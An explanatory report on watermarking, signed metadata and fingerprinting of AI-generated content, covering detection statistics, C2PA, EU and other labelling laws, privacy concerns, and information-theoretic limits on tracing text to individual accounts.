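# Collusion-resistant fingerprinting and the limits of tracing AI outputs

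## What can a mark on an AI output prove?

Digital fingerprinting techniques trace a leaked copy of a film, program or document to the person who received it. The distributor hides a slightly different mark in each copy and records who received which. If a copy leaks, the distributor reads its mark and looks up the recipient. The usual way to defeat this is collusion, in which several recipients compare their copies, find where they differ, and blend them into a new version that matches none of the originals. *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (Shaw and Boneh, 1994) studies how to assign marks when users can collude, and later theory gives fairly exact results on what a distributor can and cannot learn.

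A provider, the company or body that runs a generative AI model, can mark the model's outputs in two ways. It can hide a watermark in the content, a statistical signal that readers do not notice but that someone with the right key can detect. Or it can attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed note in the file about the file's origin. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required providers in its market to mark AI-generated content, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). That document also explains the mark Anthropic uses for its Claude models, which is identical for every user. To name a user, a provider would need a fingerprint, a mark that differs from one user to the next, and users could then collude against it.

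### The film screeners

The standard example is the watermarking of "screeners", the advance copies of films that Hollywood studios send to people who vote on awards. In January 2004 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an arrest over films that had appeared online, many of them before their release (*Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement*, 2004). The studios had added a new watermark to the screeners that identified each tape. Investigators examined seven films from the internet and used the watermark to trace all seven to one recipient, the actor Carmine Caridi. Caridi admitted sending his screeners to a man in Illinois, who pleaded guilty that April (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004). The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled Caridi. The theory of fingerprinting is about ten years older than this case.

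In 2015 the FBI traced an online copy of *The Hateful Eight* to the co-head of a production company. An office assistant had signed for the disc, and the executive said he had never touched it, according to Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015). The trace may have been accurate, but it identified only the disc and the office that received it, so someone still had to find out who had made the copy. Tracing an AI output to an account has the same limit, because people share, lend and steal accounts.

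### Four claims

People often confuse four claims about a piece of content: that an AI made it, that it came from provider X, that it came from account Y, and that no AI made it.

A watermark is most directly relevant to the claim about provider X. Anyone who holds X's key can test the text for the mark, which is called detection. The test can match text from elsewhere by chance (a false positive) or miss text that X's model wrote (a false negative). Cryptographers call a mark sound if it avoids false positives and complete if it avoids false negatives. Even a correct positive shows only that X's model was involved in producing the text. According to Anthropic, the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even though the ideas are someone else's.

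If the test for X is positive, an AI contributed to the text, so the first claim holds in that weak sense. A negative result leaves open whether any AI was involved, because no single key covers all models. Programs such as GPTZero address that general question directly by looking for habits of style. They need no help from providers, but they offer no guarantee about false positives. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) cites cases of students wrongly accused because of such tools, and evidence that false accusations fall more often on non-native writers of English.

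The claim about account Y requires tracing, and its characteristic error is the false accusation, in which the evidence points to a user who had no part in the text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) explains why a provider might want to trace, using the example of a scammer who runs a romance fraud through a chatbot. The victims will not test messages for a watermark, and a platform that detects and bans the bot only drives the scammer to another platform. Tracing the messages to an account would let the provider cut off access or hand the matter to the police. But tracing is harder than detection, and *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a range of text lengths at which nobody can tell which user a text came from, even though it can be shown to be machine-made.

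Instead of marking outputs, a provider could keep a log of them all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered this in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, while he was working on watermarks at OpenAI. He thought it might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but worried that answering queries against the log could reveal what other customers had been writing. He also noted that a match means little if anybody might produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

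A missing mark never proves the last claim, that no AI made the text. That would require every model in the world to mark everything it writes, with a mark that is detectable in any text and that nobody can remove. None of these conditions holds, so anyone who treats a missing mark as proof of human authorship may be relying on a false negative. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists ordinary reasons why even Claude's own output may show no mark: the passage is short, someone has paraphrased or translated it, it came from a model that predates the marks, or a conversion or screenshot has dropped the file's metadata. Other providers' models add to the problem. For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, 200 of those by provider X's models, and X's test makes no errors. The test flags those 200 essays and leaves 800, of which 300 are AI-written. An essay without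 X's mark therefore still has a 37.5% chance of being AI-written, down from 50% before the test.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Cohen and colleagues note that GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and splits the word "watermarking" into "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The provider's software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt usually gives a different answer the second time.

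How much room the draw leaves depends on the sentence. After "The weather today was cold and", Anthropic observes, both "overcast" and "grey" are good candidates, and few readers would care which one appears. After "2 + 2 =" there is one sensible token. Entropy measures the difference. If the candidates have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy of the choice is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \text{ bits.}$$

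An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy rate is the average entropy per token over a long text. A watermark can carry information only in choices that could have gone another way, so the entropy rate limits how much it can carry per token. The rate is low in much computer code and factual prose, and in passages the model has memorised.

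### Steering the choice with a green list

The simplest way to use this room is to favour some tokens over others, by a rule that depends on a key. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the following procedure for each new token:

1. Feed the previous token into a keyed hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random.
2. Use that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, say of equal size.
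3. Add a fixed boost to the model's scores for all green tokens, and recompute the probabilities.
4. Sample the next token from the new probabilities.

The boost has little effect unless the model has more than one plausible next token. A boost of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the model was choosing evenly between a green token and a red one, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But a red token with a probability of 99.9% stays above 99%, even if every alternative is green.

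To test a text, the detector recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. Someone who wrote without knowledge of the key will hit green about half the time, as if tossing a coin. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green and the green list holds half the vocabulary, the z-score

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

gives the surplus in standard deviations. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. Chance predicts 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.2$. Text from a source that does not know the key would score this high about once in 90,000 tries.

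Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at $z = 4$, which a 200-token text passes with 129 green tokens. About 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass by chance, so a university that screens a million honest essays should expect to flag about 30 of them. In a summary of watermarking research, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute imagines a teacher who will penalise a student only if the odds of an accident are below one in a billion. This requires a z-score of about 6, or 143 green tokens out of 200. Marked text can often meet this standard. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with a small open model, 200-token outputs averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% passed the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model had reproduced human text from memory.

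The calculation also assumes that the tokens' colours are independent, like separate coin tosses. A human text that repeats one phrase many times can break this assumption, because the same pair of words always gets the same colour. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Keyed randomness

A green list changes what the model writes, and the changes don't cancel out over many keys, even though every word is green as often as it is red. Suppose the model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the boost is again 2. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to about 95%. If only the other word is green, it falls to 24%. If both have the same colour, it stays at 70%. The average over the four colourings is about 65%, so the mark makes the less likely word more common.

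Another approach, which Aaronson described in 2022, leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the source of the randomness. The provider samples with numbers from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same, but someone who saw all the moves and knew the digits could tell afterwards that the moves came from pi.

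Suppose the model is choosing between two words and gives word A a probability $p = 0.7$ and word B the remaining 0.3. The key yields a number $u$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The software writes A if $u \le 0.7$ and B otherwise. A still appears with probability 0.7 to a reader who does not know $u$, but the choice is fixed in advance for someone who does.

The detector has $u$ but usually not $p$, because it has no access to the prompt. Christ and colleagues therefore score each choice using only $u$, as $\ln(1/u)$ if the text has A and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ if it has B. In text that is independent of the key, the score averages exactly 1 per choice. In marked text, A tends to appear when $u$ is small and B when $u$ is large, which raises the average to $1 + \ln 2 \cdot H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice in bits. For the 70/30 choice this is 1.61. Over 200 such choices,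 unmarked text would score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, and marked text about 322. A choice with no entropy has the same average score in both kinds of text, so it carries no mark.

### Distortion-free and undetectable

Keyed randomness raises the question of what "no change to the text" should mean, and researchers have given two answers.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) calls a mark distortion-free if each output's probability, averaged over all keys, is the same as under the original model. The 70/30 rule above meets this definition. According to *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026), one configuration of SynthID-Text, the Google method behind Claude's mark, also meets it at the level of a single token.

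The definition covers one response at a time, but a provider uses one key to answer many queries. *Mark My Words* (2023) notes that with a fixed key and a fixed prompt, schemes of this kind return the same text every time. A user could ask for the 70/30 choice 20 times and get A every time. The unmarked model would do that in about one of every 1,250 such runs. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each response at a random point in a long list of keyed numbers. For the distortion to stay negligible over $Q$ responses of $m$ tokens each, the list must grow faster than $mQ^2$. For a million responses of 1,000 tokens, $mQ^2$ is $10^{15}$, and the detector's computation grows in proportion to the length of the list.

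Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a mark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even if the program can query both as often as its running time allows and base each prompt on earlier answers. The term is slightly misleading, since the provider can still detect the mark with the key. Their scheme samples the opening of each response with ordinary randomness until the opening has enough entropy to be practically unique. It then feeds the opening into the keyed function, so that each response gets fresh numbers. The detector tries every possible opening in turn.

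*Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes preserving the output distribution, or being distortion-free, as a weaker property than undetectability. This is right for a provider with many customers, though strictly neither definition implies the other. Distortion-free means that a single marked response has exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one, whatever computing power the observer has. Undetectable means that marked and unmarked outputs are nearly indistinguishable over many responses, but only to observers with limited computing power.

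### Three users who would rather not be found

Both definitions protect the quality of the text and the secrecy of the mark, but they don't cover tampering. What happens when a user tampers with the output depends on who the user is.

Someone can remove a file's signed metadata by re-saving the file or taking a screenshot of it. This leaves any watermark in the content in place.

The paraphraser rewrites the text by hand or with another model. Aaronson expected his mark to survive a few inserted or deleted words and some reordered sentences, but conceded that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat it.

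The combiner pools outputs from several accounts or several providers and publishes a blend. Cohen and colleagues describe three people who write a shoddy legal brief together, each using text from their own chatbot sessions and adding some they wrote themselves. A good fingerprint should identify at least one of the three and no one outside the group. Film distributors face the same problem when reviewers splice scenes from their separate copies. Fingerprinting theory offers a solution, provided the reviewers cannot alter any hidden bit that is the same in all their copies.

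## What do today's marks promise, and what is left when metadata is stripped?

The marks Anthropic and OpenAI now put on their models' outputs are simpler than fingerprints because they do not identify the user. Both companies attach signed metadata to images, and OpenAI also hides a watermark in images and audio. Plain text has no place for metadata, so a watermark is the only mark it can carry.

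### What a signature covers

Signed metadata usually follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use the same standard, and the metadata goes by the name "Content Credentials". In its technical specification, C2PA describes a set of statements, called assertions, about matters such as who made a file, what device captured it and how people edited it. For an AI-generated image, the provider's software works roughly as follows:

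1. It writes the assertions, for instance that an AI model generated the image, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short number that changes if even one byte of the data changes. It records this hash as a further assertion, the "hard binding".
3. It hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the provider's private key.
4. It puts the assertions, the claim, the signature and a certificate naming the provider into the file. This bundle is the manifest.

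The certificates are of the X.509 type, which websites also use. C2PA (2025) explains that its designers preferred existing, well-tested standards to new ones.

Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the public key in the certificate. If someone has changed an assertion, its hash no longer matches and the check fails, as the anonymous explainer site imgkey describes. The check also fails if someone changes the image or moves a genuine manifest to a different one, because the image's hash no longer matches.

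A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key made the manifest's statements about exactly this file. The statements could still be false, and the key could belong to anyone, so a careful reader also checks who signed. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the company's checking tool reports a detection only if the manifest is valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and records that AI generated the image. A genuine manifest from a camera maker therefore gives a negative result.

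### How files lose their metadata

Removing a manifest requires no attack on the cryptography. The manifest sits next to the image data in the file, and a program that re-saves the picture may write only the image data, leaving an ordinary unsigned image. A screenshot is also unsigned, because the operating system creates a new file from the pixels on the screen.

A signature makes forgery hard but does not prevent deletion. It could discourage deletion only if people distrusted files without one. Web browsers similarly warn about sites without a valid certificate, which works because nearly every serious site has one. Most images have no Content Credentials, so their absence is no reason for suspicion.

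Much of the deletion is accidental. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads and resizing among the causes. In C2PA's early years, social platforms re-encoded pictures on upload and discarded the manifests, according to imgkey, which gives no counts by platform. OpenAI's list suggests that uploading was still a risk in May 2026.

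When a platform compresses a picture, the bytes change and the hard binding fails, even though the picture looks the same. Copying the old metadata across doesn't fix this, so the platform would need to sign a new manifest that records the compression and refers back to the old one. OpenAI has had its image tools certified as C2PA-conformant so that platforms can read the metadata and pass it on, but it cannot make them.

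### Finding a lost record

A producer can keep a second copy of the manifest in a registry and hide the record's number in the image as a watermark. If a platform strips the manifest from the file, a reader's software can still read the watermark, look up the number and retrieve the copy. C2PA calls this link a soft binding because it doesn't depend on the file's exact bytes.

imgkey compares the two bindings. Re-encoding a JPEG breaks the hard binding and leaves the soft one intact, and cropping a picture by 10% usually does the same. Heavy editing breaks both. So does an attack in which someone has a model generate the picture afresh.

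The registry can also work without a watermark, by computing a number from how each picture looks, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The industry calls this "fingerprinting" too, but "perceptual hash" is a better name, because the method adds nothing to the picture and does not distinguish one user's copy from another's. Its weakness is that unrelated pictures sometimes match. Systems of this kind have false-positive rates of around one in a million, according to imgkey, and a larger registry produces more false matches per search. If one in a million is the rate for a single comparison, a search of 100 million stored pictures would turn up about 100 unrelated ones.

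Both versions also need the registry to last. If its operator closes down or deletes old records, a reader may recover a number from the watermark but find no matching record.

A watermark that points to a record differs from file to file. If the provider also logs which account generated each file, the watermark works as a fingerprint, even if it wasn't designed as one. Users could then collude against it by blending several pictures.

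For text, the usual fallback is a log of outputs, like the one Aaronson considered. The provider converts each stored passage and any text someone wants to check into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then reports a match if two lists are close enough. Because the search compares meanings, it can succeed after light rewording. A match can also lead directly to an account.

A log covers only the outputs the provider has kept. If the provider deletes outputs after 30 days, the log can't be used to trace text that a user holds back for longer than that. Keeping outputs longer means holding a large archive of private conversations that thieves, employees and courts might want to read. Aaronson's worry that answers to queries could expose other customers' writing also applies, especially if the search accepts approximate matches.

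Near-matches are also more dangerous in a log than in a picture registry, because a log entry has an account attached. Suppose the log holds a billion passages and the comparison wrongly matches an unrelated pair once in 10 billion tries. A search on text by someone who has never used the model would still have about a 10% chance of matching somebody's account. Genuine matches can also mislead. If a teacher pastes a student's essay into a chatbot to correct the grammar, a later search on the student's own text would find a near-copy under the teacher's account.

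### The marks in use

Google has built its watermark, SynthID, into its Gemini models and released the text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026). The text version, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses keyed randomness to choose among words. Before publishing, DeepMind served marked text to part of Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked text. Anthropic reports that there was no statistically significant difference.

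Claude's text mark is a version of the same method. OpenAI also uses SynthID, for images since May 2026 and for audio since July. For text, it developed its own method, textGrain, announced on October 5. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI said textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID. OpenAI gave no figures for that comparison.

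The two companies' text marks compare as follows:

| | Claude | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Where the mark is on | Worldwide, on supported models | EU, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users; elsewhere only if an API customer turns it on |
| Who can use the detector | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
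| Does it identify the user? | No | No |

The difference in coverage affects how to interpret a negative result. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI decided against a global default, so most text that ChatGPT writes for people outside the EU has no mark. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can leave the mark off in any country.

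Anthropic warns that Claude's mark may be unreliable on six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if a developer changes the settings that control how random the sampling is. The mark is also weak in text that Claude has only proofread, because it can appear only in words that Claude chose, and a few corrected commas and verbs may be too little to detect. The proofreading limit comes from the method, so it should apply to Gemini's text as well.

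Rijo reports OpenAI's published figures for its detector. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

A false-positive rate of 1% may be good enough for a rough survey, but it is too high for an accusation. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 10 of them carry the mark. The detector will find about 8 of the 10 but also flag about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

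OpenAI could lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more marked text. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much more, assuming that the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, 80% detection at a 1% false-positive rate means the two averages are about 3.2 standard deviations apart. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of 4 standard deviations, detection would fall from 80% to about 20%. At one false positive in a billion, the standard of the imaginary teacher in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, it would fall to about 0.2%. An unedited passage would need at least 900 tokens, or about 700 words, to bring detection back to 80% at that standard.

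These error rates help explain why both companies restrict their text detectors while anyone can check an image. OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false positives. A public detector would also help people remove a mark, since they could edit a text and test it again until the result was negative. OpenAI limits the rate of queries to its image and audio checker and forbids customers to use it this way.

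OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as still early technologies with significant limitations. In its guide for developers, OpenAI also warns against inferring an account or an individual creator from any result.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main reason these text marks exist. Article 50(2), which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces in Italian, obliges providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article exempts standard editing and systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations. Systems already on the market when the duty took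 effect in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

Article 50(2) thus concerns the first of the four claims, that an AI made the content. It does not require a mark that identifies the provider or the user.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out the technical detail. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that demonstrates compliance another way must show that its measures are adequate. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

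The Code's drafters concluded that no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that most content therefore needs two layers: signed metadata, and a watermark that can survive if someone strips the metadata. Free-form text needs only one layer. Perceptual hashes and logs are optional. The law firm PLMJ notes that the Code recommends logs mainly for text, and that neither hashes nor logs are sufficient alone.

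The Code gives text the least protection. An image that loses its metadata may still have its watermark, but once a text loses its watermark, it can be identified only if the provider kept a log.

Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, free of charge in most cases. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts, because text marks are less reliable. They must preserve the metadata in files that users give their systems, and their terms of use must forbid users from deliberately removing marks. A provider can close an account for breaking that rule, but only if it can identify the account.

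At present, someone with an unknown file has to try each provider's detector in turn, and the errors add up. If 20 providers each had a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors were independent, about 18% of human-written texts would set off at least one of them. Signatories to the Code must adopt a common solution by February 2, 2027. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, quotes two options from the Code. Providers can use an industry standard that routes each query to the right detector, or they can put a "publicly readable signpost" in the content to indicate which detector to use. The signpost seems hard to implement in plain text, because anyone who can read it can probably also remove it.

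Before the Code was final, a study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques against five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. It defined robustness by resilience to editing, and reliability partly by how hard the mark is to learn and forge. None of the five covers users who combine outputs to avoid being traced. This omission is reasonable for a law about detection, because users whose outputs carry the same mark have no differences between marks to compare.

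The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, according to the policy institute CEPA, but several states have passed laws. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to large providers and covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider's detection tool must not reveal personal information it finds in the content.

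China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require providers to put their name or code and a content number in a file's metadata. They also require visible labels in many cases. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request, but it must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

None of these laws requires a mark that names the user. China's comes closest, because the provider must be able to identify who received certain unlabelled content. The identifiers in California and China could also lead to an account if the provider stores the identifier with the account, but neither labelling rule generally requires this.

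### The privacy objection

Some advocates worry that personal information will enter the marks anyway. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, raised this concern about the second draft of the EU Code. The draft acknowledged privacy concerns about two techniques but not about signed metadata, which most providers would use. WITNESS did not think the EU's general data protection law was enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata and signatories would make inconsistent choices without explicit guidance.

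The final Code partly addresses this. It encourages signatories to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", as quoted by IPTC. If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, the Code recommends keeping it separate from the AI label. The C2PA standard itself does not rule out names, and an early version of the specification allowed producers to add the credentials of individuals who had worked on a file.

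The broader objection to marks that identify people is that they would cover everybody's writing to catch a few offenders. Suppose someone writes a report of police abuse and has Claude translate it for foreign journalists. The translation carries Claude's watermark, which stays in the text when a newspaper prints it. Today a detector would show only that Claude was probably involved. If the mark encoded the user's account, the police could use it to look for the source, and the EU Code guarantees law enforcement free access to detectors.

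A provider could reduce this risk by keeping two keys, one for public detection and one for tracing, and using the second only under a court order. That would help identify the romance scammer in Cohen and colleagues' example, which a mark shared by all users can't do. But anyone with the tracing key could still link every marked text to an account. Writers would have to rely on the provider's security and on the courts of whichever country demanded the trace, so whether the arrangement is acceptable depends largely on the country.

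Even a mark that leaves out names could help a provider trace an image to an account. The sample result for an image in OpenAI's developer guide includes the model and the time of generation, to the second. A provider that keeps logs could look up which accounts used that model in that second, and the list might be short.

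## How much text does it take to name one user among many?

Tracing is easiest when a single user copies a model's output and publishes it unchanged. Suppose the provider has $N$ accounts and gives each its own key, so accounts tend to get different wording for the same prompt. The tracer holds all $N$ keys and has to work out which account a text came from.

The text must carry enough information to rule out every other account. A yes-or-no clue can at best halve the list of suspects, so singling out one of a billion accounts takes at least 30 clues. Cohen and colleagues state this minimum as $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ accounts. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so they give information in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, so a billion accounts require 20.7 nats.

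Detection only has to choose between "marked" and "unmarked", however many accounts there are. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, worked out how often even the best detector must miss marked text. If the mark causes no distortion, the miss rate is at least

$$\sum_x \max\big(Q(x) - \alpha,\ 0\big),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the model writes text $x$, and $\alpha$ is the highest false-positive rate the provider will accept. The formula does not contain $N$. It depends only on how predictable the text is. Suppose a model answers a factual question with the same sentence 90% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 1%. A person could write that sentence too, so the detector may flag it under at most 1% of keys, and it will miss at least 89% of the model's responses. If every possible response is rarer than $\alpha$, the minimum miss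 rate is zero.

### A lower bound from Fano's inequality

A green list conveys information by changing the model's probabilities, and the size of the change limits how much it can convey. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the unmarked model gives word $w$ probability $p_w$ and the marked model gives it $q_w$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_w q_w \log \frac{q_w}{p_w} \text{ nats.}$$

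When a boost of 2 raises a green word from 50% to 88%, $D$ is 0.33 nats.

Li and colleagues use $D$ to find the minimum length for tracing. They credit the bound to earlier fingerprinting theory, of which it is the simplest case. It applies even to a tracer with unlimited computing power:

1. If all accounts are equally likely at the start, the tracer's uncertainty is $\log N$ nats.
2. Each token reveals at most $D$ nats about the account. The exact amount is the average divergence of each account's probabilities from the mixture over all accounts. Measuring from the unmarked model instead can only give a larger number, and that number is at most $D$.
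3. After $n$ tokens, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at least $\log N - nD$.
4. Suppose the tracer now guesses and is wrong with probability $P_e$. A helper could remove all remaining uncertainty by saying whether the guess was right, which takes at most $\log 2$ nats, and by naming the true account if it was wrong, which takes at most $\log N$ nats. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $\log 2 + P_e \log N$. This step is Fano's inequality.
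5. Combining the last two steps gives

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{nD + \log 2}{\log N}.$$

Naming one of a billion accounts with an error rate of 1% requires $nD$ to be at least 19.8 nats. If every token were an even choice between a green word and a red one, with the boost above, the text would need about 60 tokens. Most tokens offer less choice, and at an average of 0.05 nats per token, the minimum is about 400 tokens. In general, tracing takes on the order of $(\log N)/D$ tokens, so a subtler mark needs a longer text.

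The bound is a minimum, and a real scheme may need several times as much text. Li and colleagues simulated 4,096 users with coin tosses in place of words. At positions that depended on the user, the mark raised the chance of heads from 50% to 58%. After 1,400 tosses, the detector found the mark 99% of the time, but the tracer named the right user only 28% of the time. After 2,200 tosses, the tracer was right 55% of the time, although the bound would allow near-certain tracing after about 650. In this scheme, each toss gave the tracer only about a quarter of $D$.

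### Detection and tracing on GPT-2

Li and colleagues also tested a real green list on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The list held a quarter of the vocabulary, and the boost was again 2. When checked with the right user's key, 62% of the tokens were green, compared with about 25% with anyone else's key.

Detection levelled off near its maximum at about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Tracing text to one user required 16 tokens with 256 users ($2^8$) and 61 tokens with 268 million ($2^{28}$), an increase of about 2.3 tokens each time the number of users doubled.

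The divergence between 62% green and 25% green is about 0.305 nats, so each extra token makes an innocent user's key less likely to reach 62% by a factor of about $e^{0.305}$. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of innocent keys that could reach 62% by chance, and offsetting this takes $0.69/0.305 \approx 2.3$ more tokens.

The detection figure is the length at which the detector finds nearly all marked text, while the tracing figure is the length at which the tracer is right half the time. This difference is why tracing seems easier than detection with 256 users. On these figures, tracing needs more text than detection only above roughly 10,000 users. With hundreds of millions of users, a provider with a passage of about 28 to 61 tokens can tell that its model wrote it but will usually name the wrong account. At 61 tokens the tracer is still wrong half the time, so an accusation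 would also be unsafe for some passages longer than that.

### Marks without distortion

The bound in terms of $D$ is weak for distortion-free marks. These marks leave word probabilities unchanged on average over keys, but any single key nearly fixes each word, so $D$ can be very large. The limit comes instead from the model's own randomness. A text of $n$ tokens with an entropy rate of $h$ nats per token contains $nh$ nats of randomness and can reveal at most that much about the account. Replacing $D$ with $h$ in the rest of the argument gives a minimum of about $(\log N)/h$ tokens.

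Li and colleagues proved that a tracer can reach this minimum. In their scheme, each user's key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each token. The provider's software uses the numbers to pick words, as in the 70/30 example of keyed randomness. Given the prompt, each list therefore produces exactly one text. The tracer first chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability of accusing any innocent user, and then examines a text as follows:

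1. Compute the probability that the unmarked model would write exactly this text.
2. If the probability is $\delta/N$ or more, name nobody.
3. Otherwise, replay every user's list and name a user whose list produces this text.

An innocent user's list produces one particular text. The tracer can accuse this user only if the real author's output is that same text and the model generates it with probability below $\delta/N$. Because the real author's output is an ordinary sample from the model, the probability of both conditions holding is less than $\delta/N$. Summing over all innocent users, the probability of accusing any of them is below $\delta$. This guarantee holds for any text length, any model, and any lists the innocent users have. The same calculation covers a text that no user generated, if the provider drew the lists at random.

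The real author's list always fits, so the tracer names someone whenever the text is rare enough. The negative logarithm of a text's probability is called its surprisal, and it grows by about $h$ nats per token. The text becomes rare enough at about

$$n \approx \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{h} \text{ tokens.}$$

This assumes that the average surprisal per token settles at the entropy rate in a long text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the two track each other closely in Llama models. But the assumption can fail for a model that sometimes writes boilerplate. In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, a source is equally likely to produce all zeros or fair coin tosses. Its average entropy is well above zero, but nobody can trace the zeros. Tracing therefore depends on the surprisal of the particular text rather than the source's average entropy.

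Suppose a provider has a billion accounts and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of any false accusation.和Distinguishing one account from the rest takes 20.7 nats, and the error limit adds 13.8, for a total of 34.5. At GPT-2's entropy rate of 3.8 nats per token, that requires about 9 tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, it requires about 345, or roughly 270 words of prose.

The one-in-a-million limit applies to each text the provider examines. If the provider examines a million texts, it could expect up to one false accusation. Keeping the total risk across all of them at one in a million would take another 13.8 nats per text.

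The provider needs less text if it can narrow the list of suspects by other means, such as the time of generation. Reducing a billion accounts to a thousand saves 13.8 nats, or 138 tokens at the lower entropy rate. If the police name one suspect before anyone tests the text, the $\log N$ term disappears. The term still applies if they found the suspect by searching all the keys.

### Keys that happen to fit

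A simpler way to trace is to name any user whose key fits the text. Li and colleagues show that an analyst demands too much text by requiring enough to bring the expected number of innocent users whose keys fit by chance below one.

If successive words are independent, the expected number of false fits is $(N-1)e^{-n r_2}$. Here $r_2 = -\log \sum_x p_x^2$, where $p_x$ is the probability of word $x$, so $r_2$ is the negative log of the probability that two independent draws give the same word. It equals $h$ when all possible words are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. An estimate based on this count is therefore about $(\log N)/r_2$ tokens, which is $h/r_2$ times the number actually needed.

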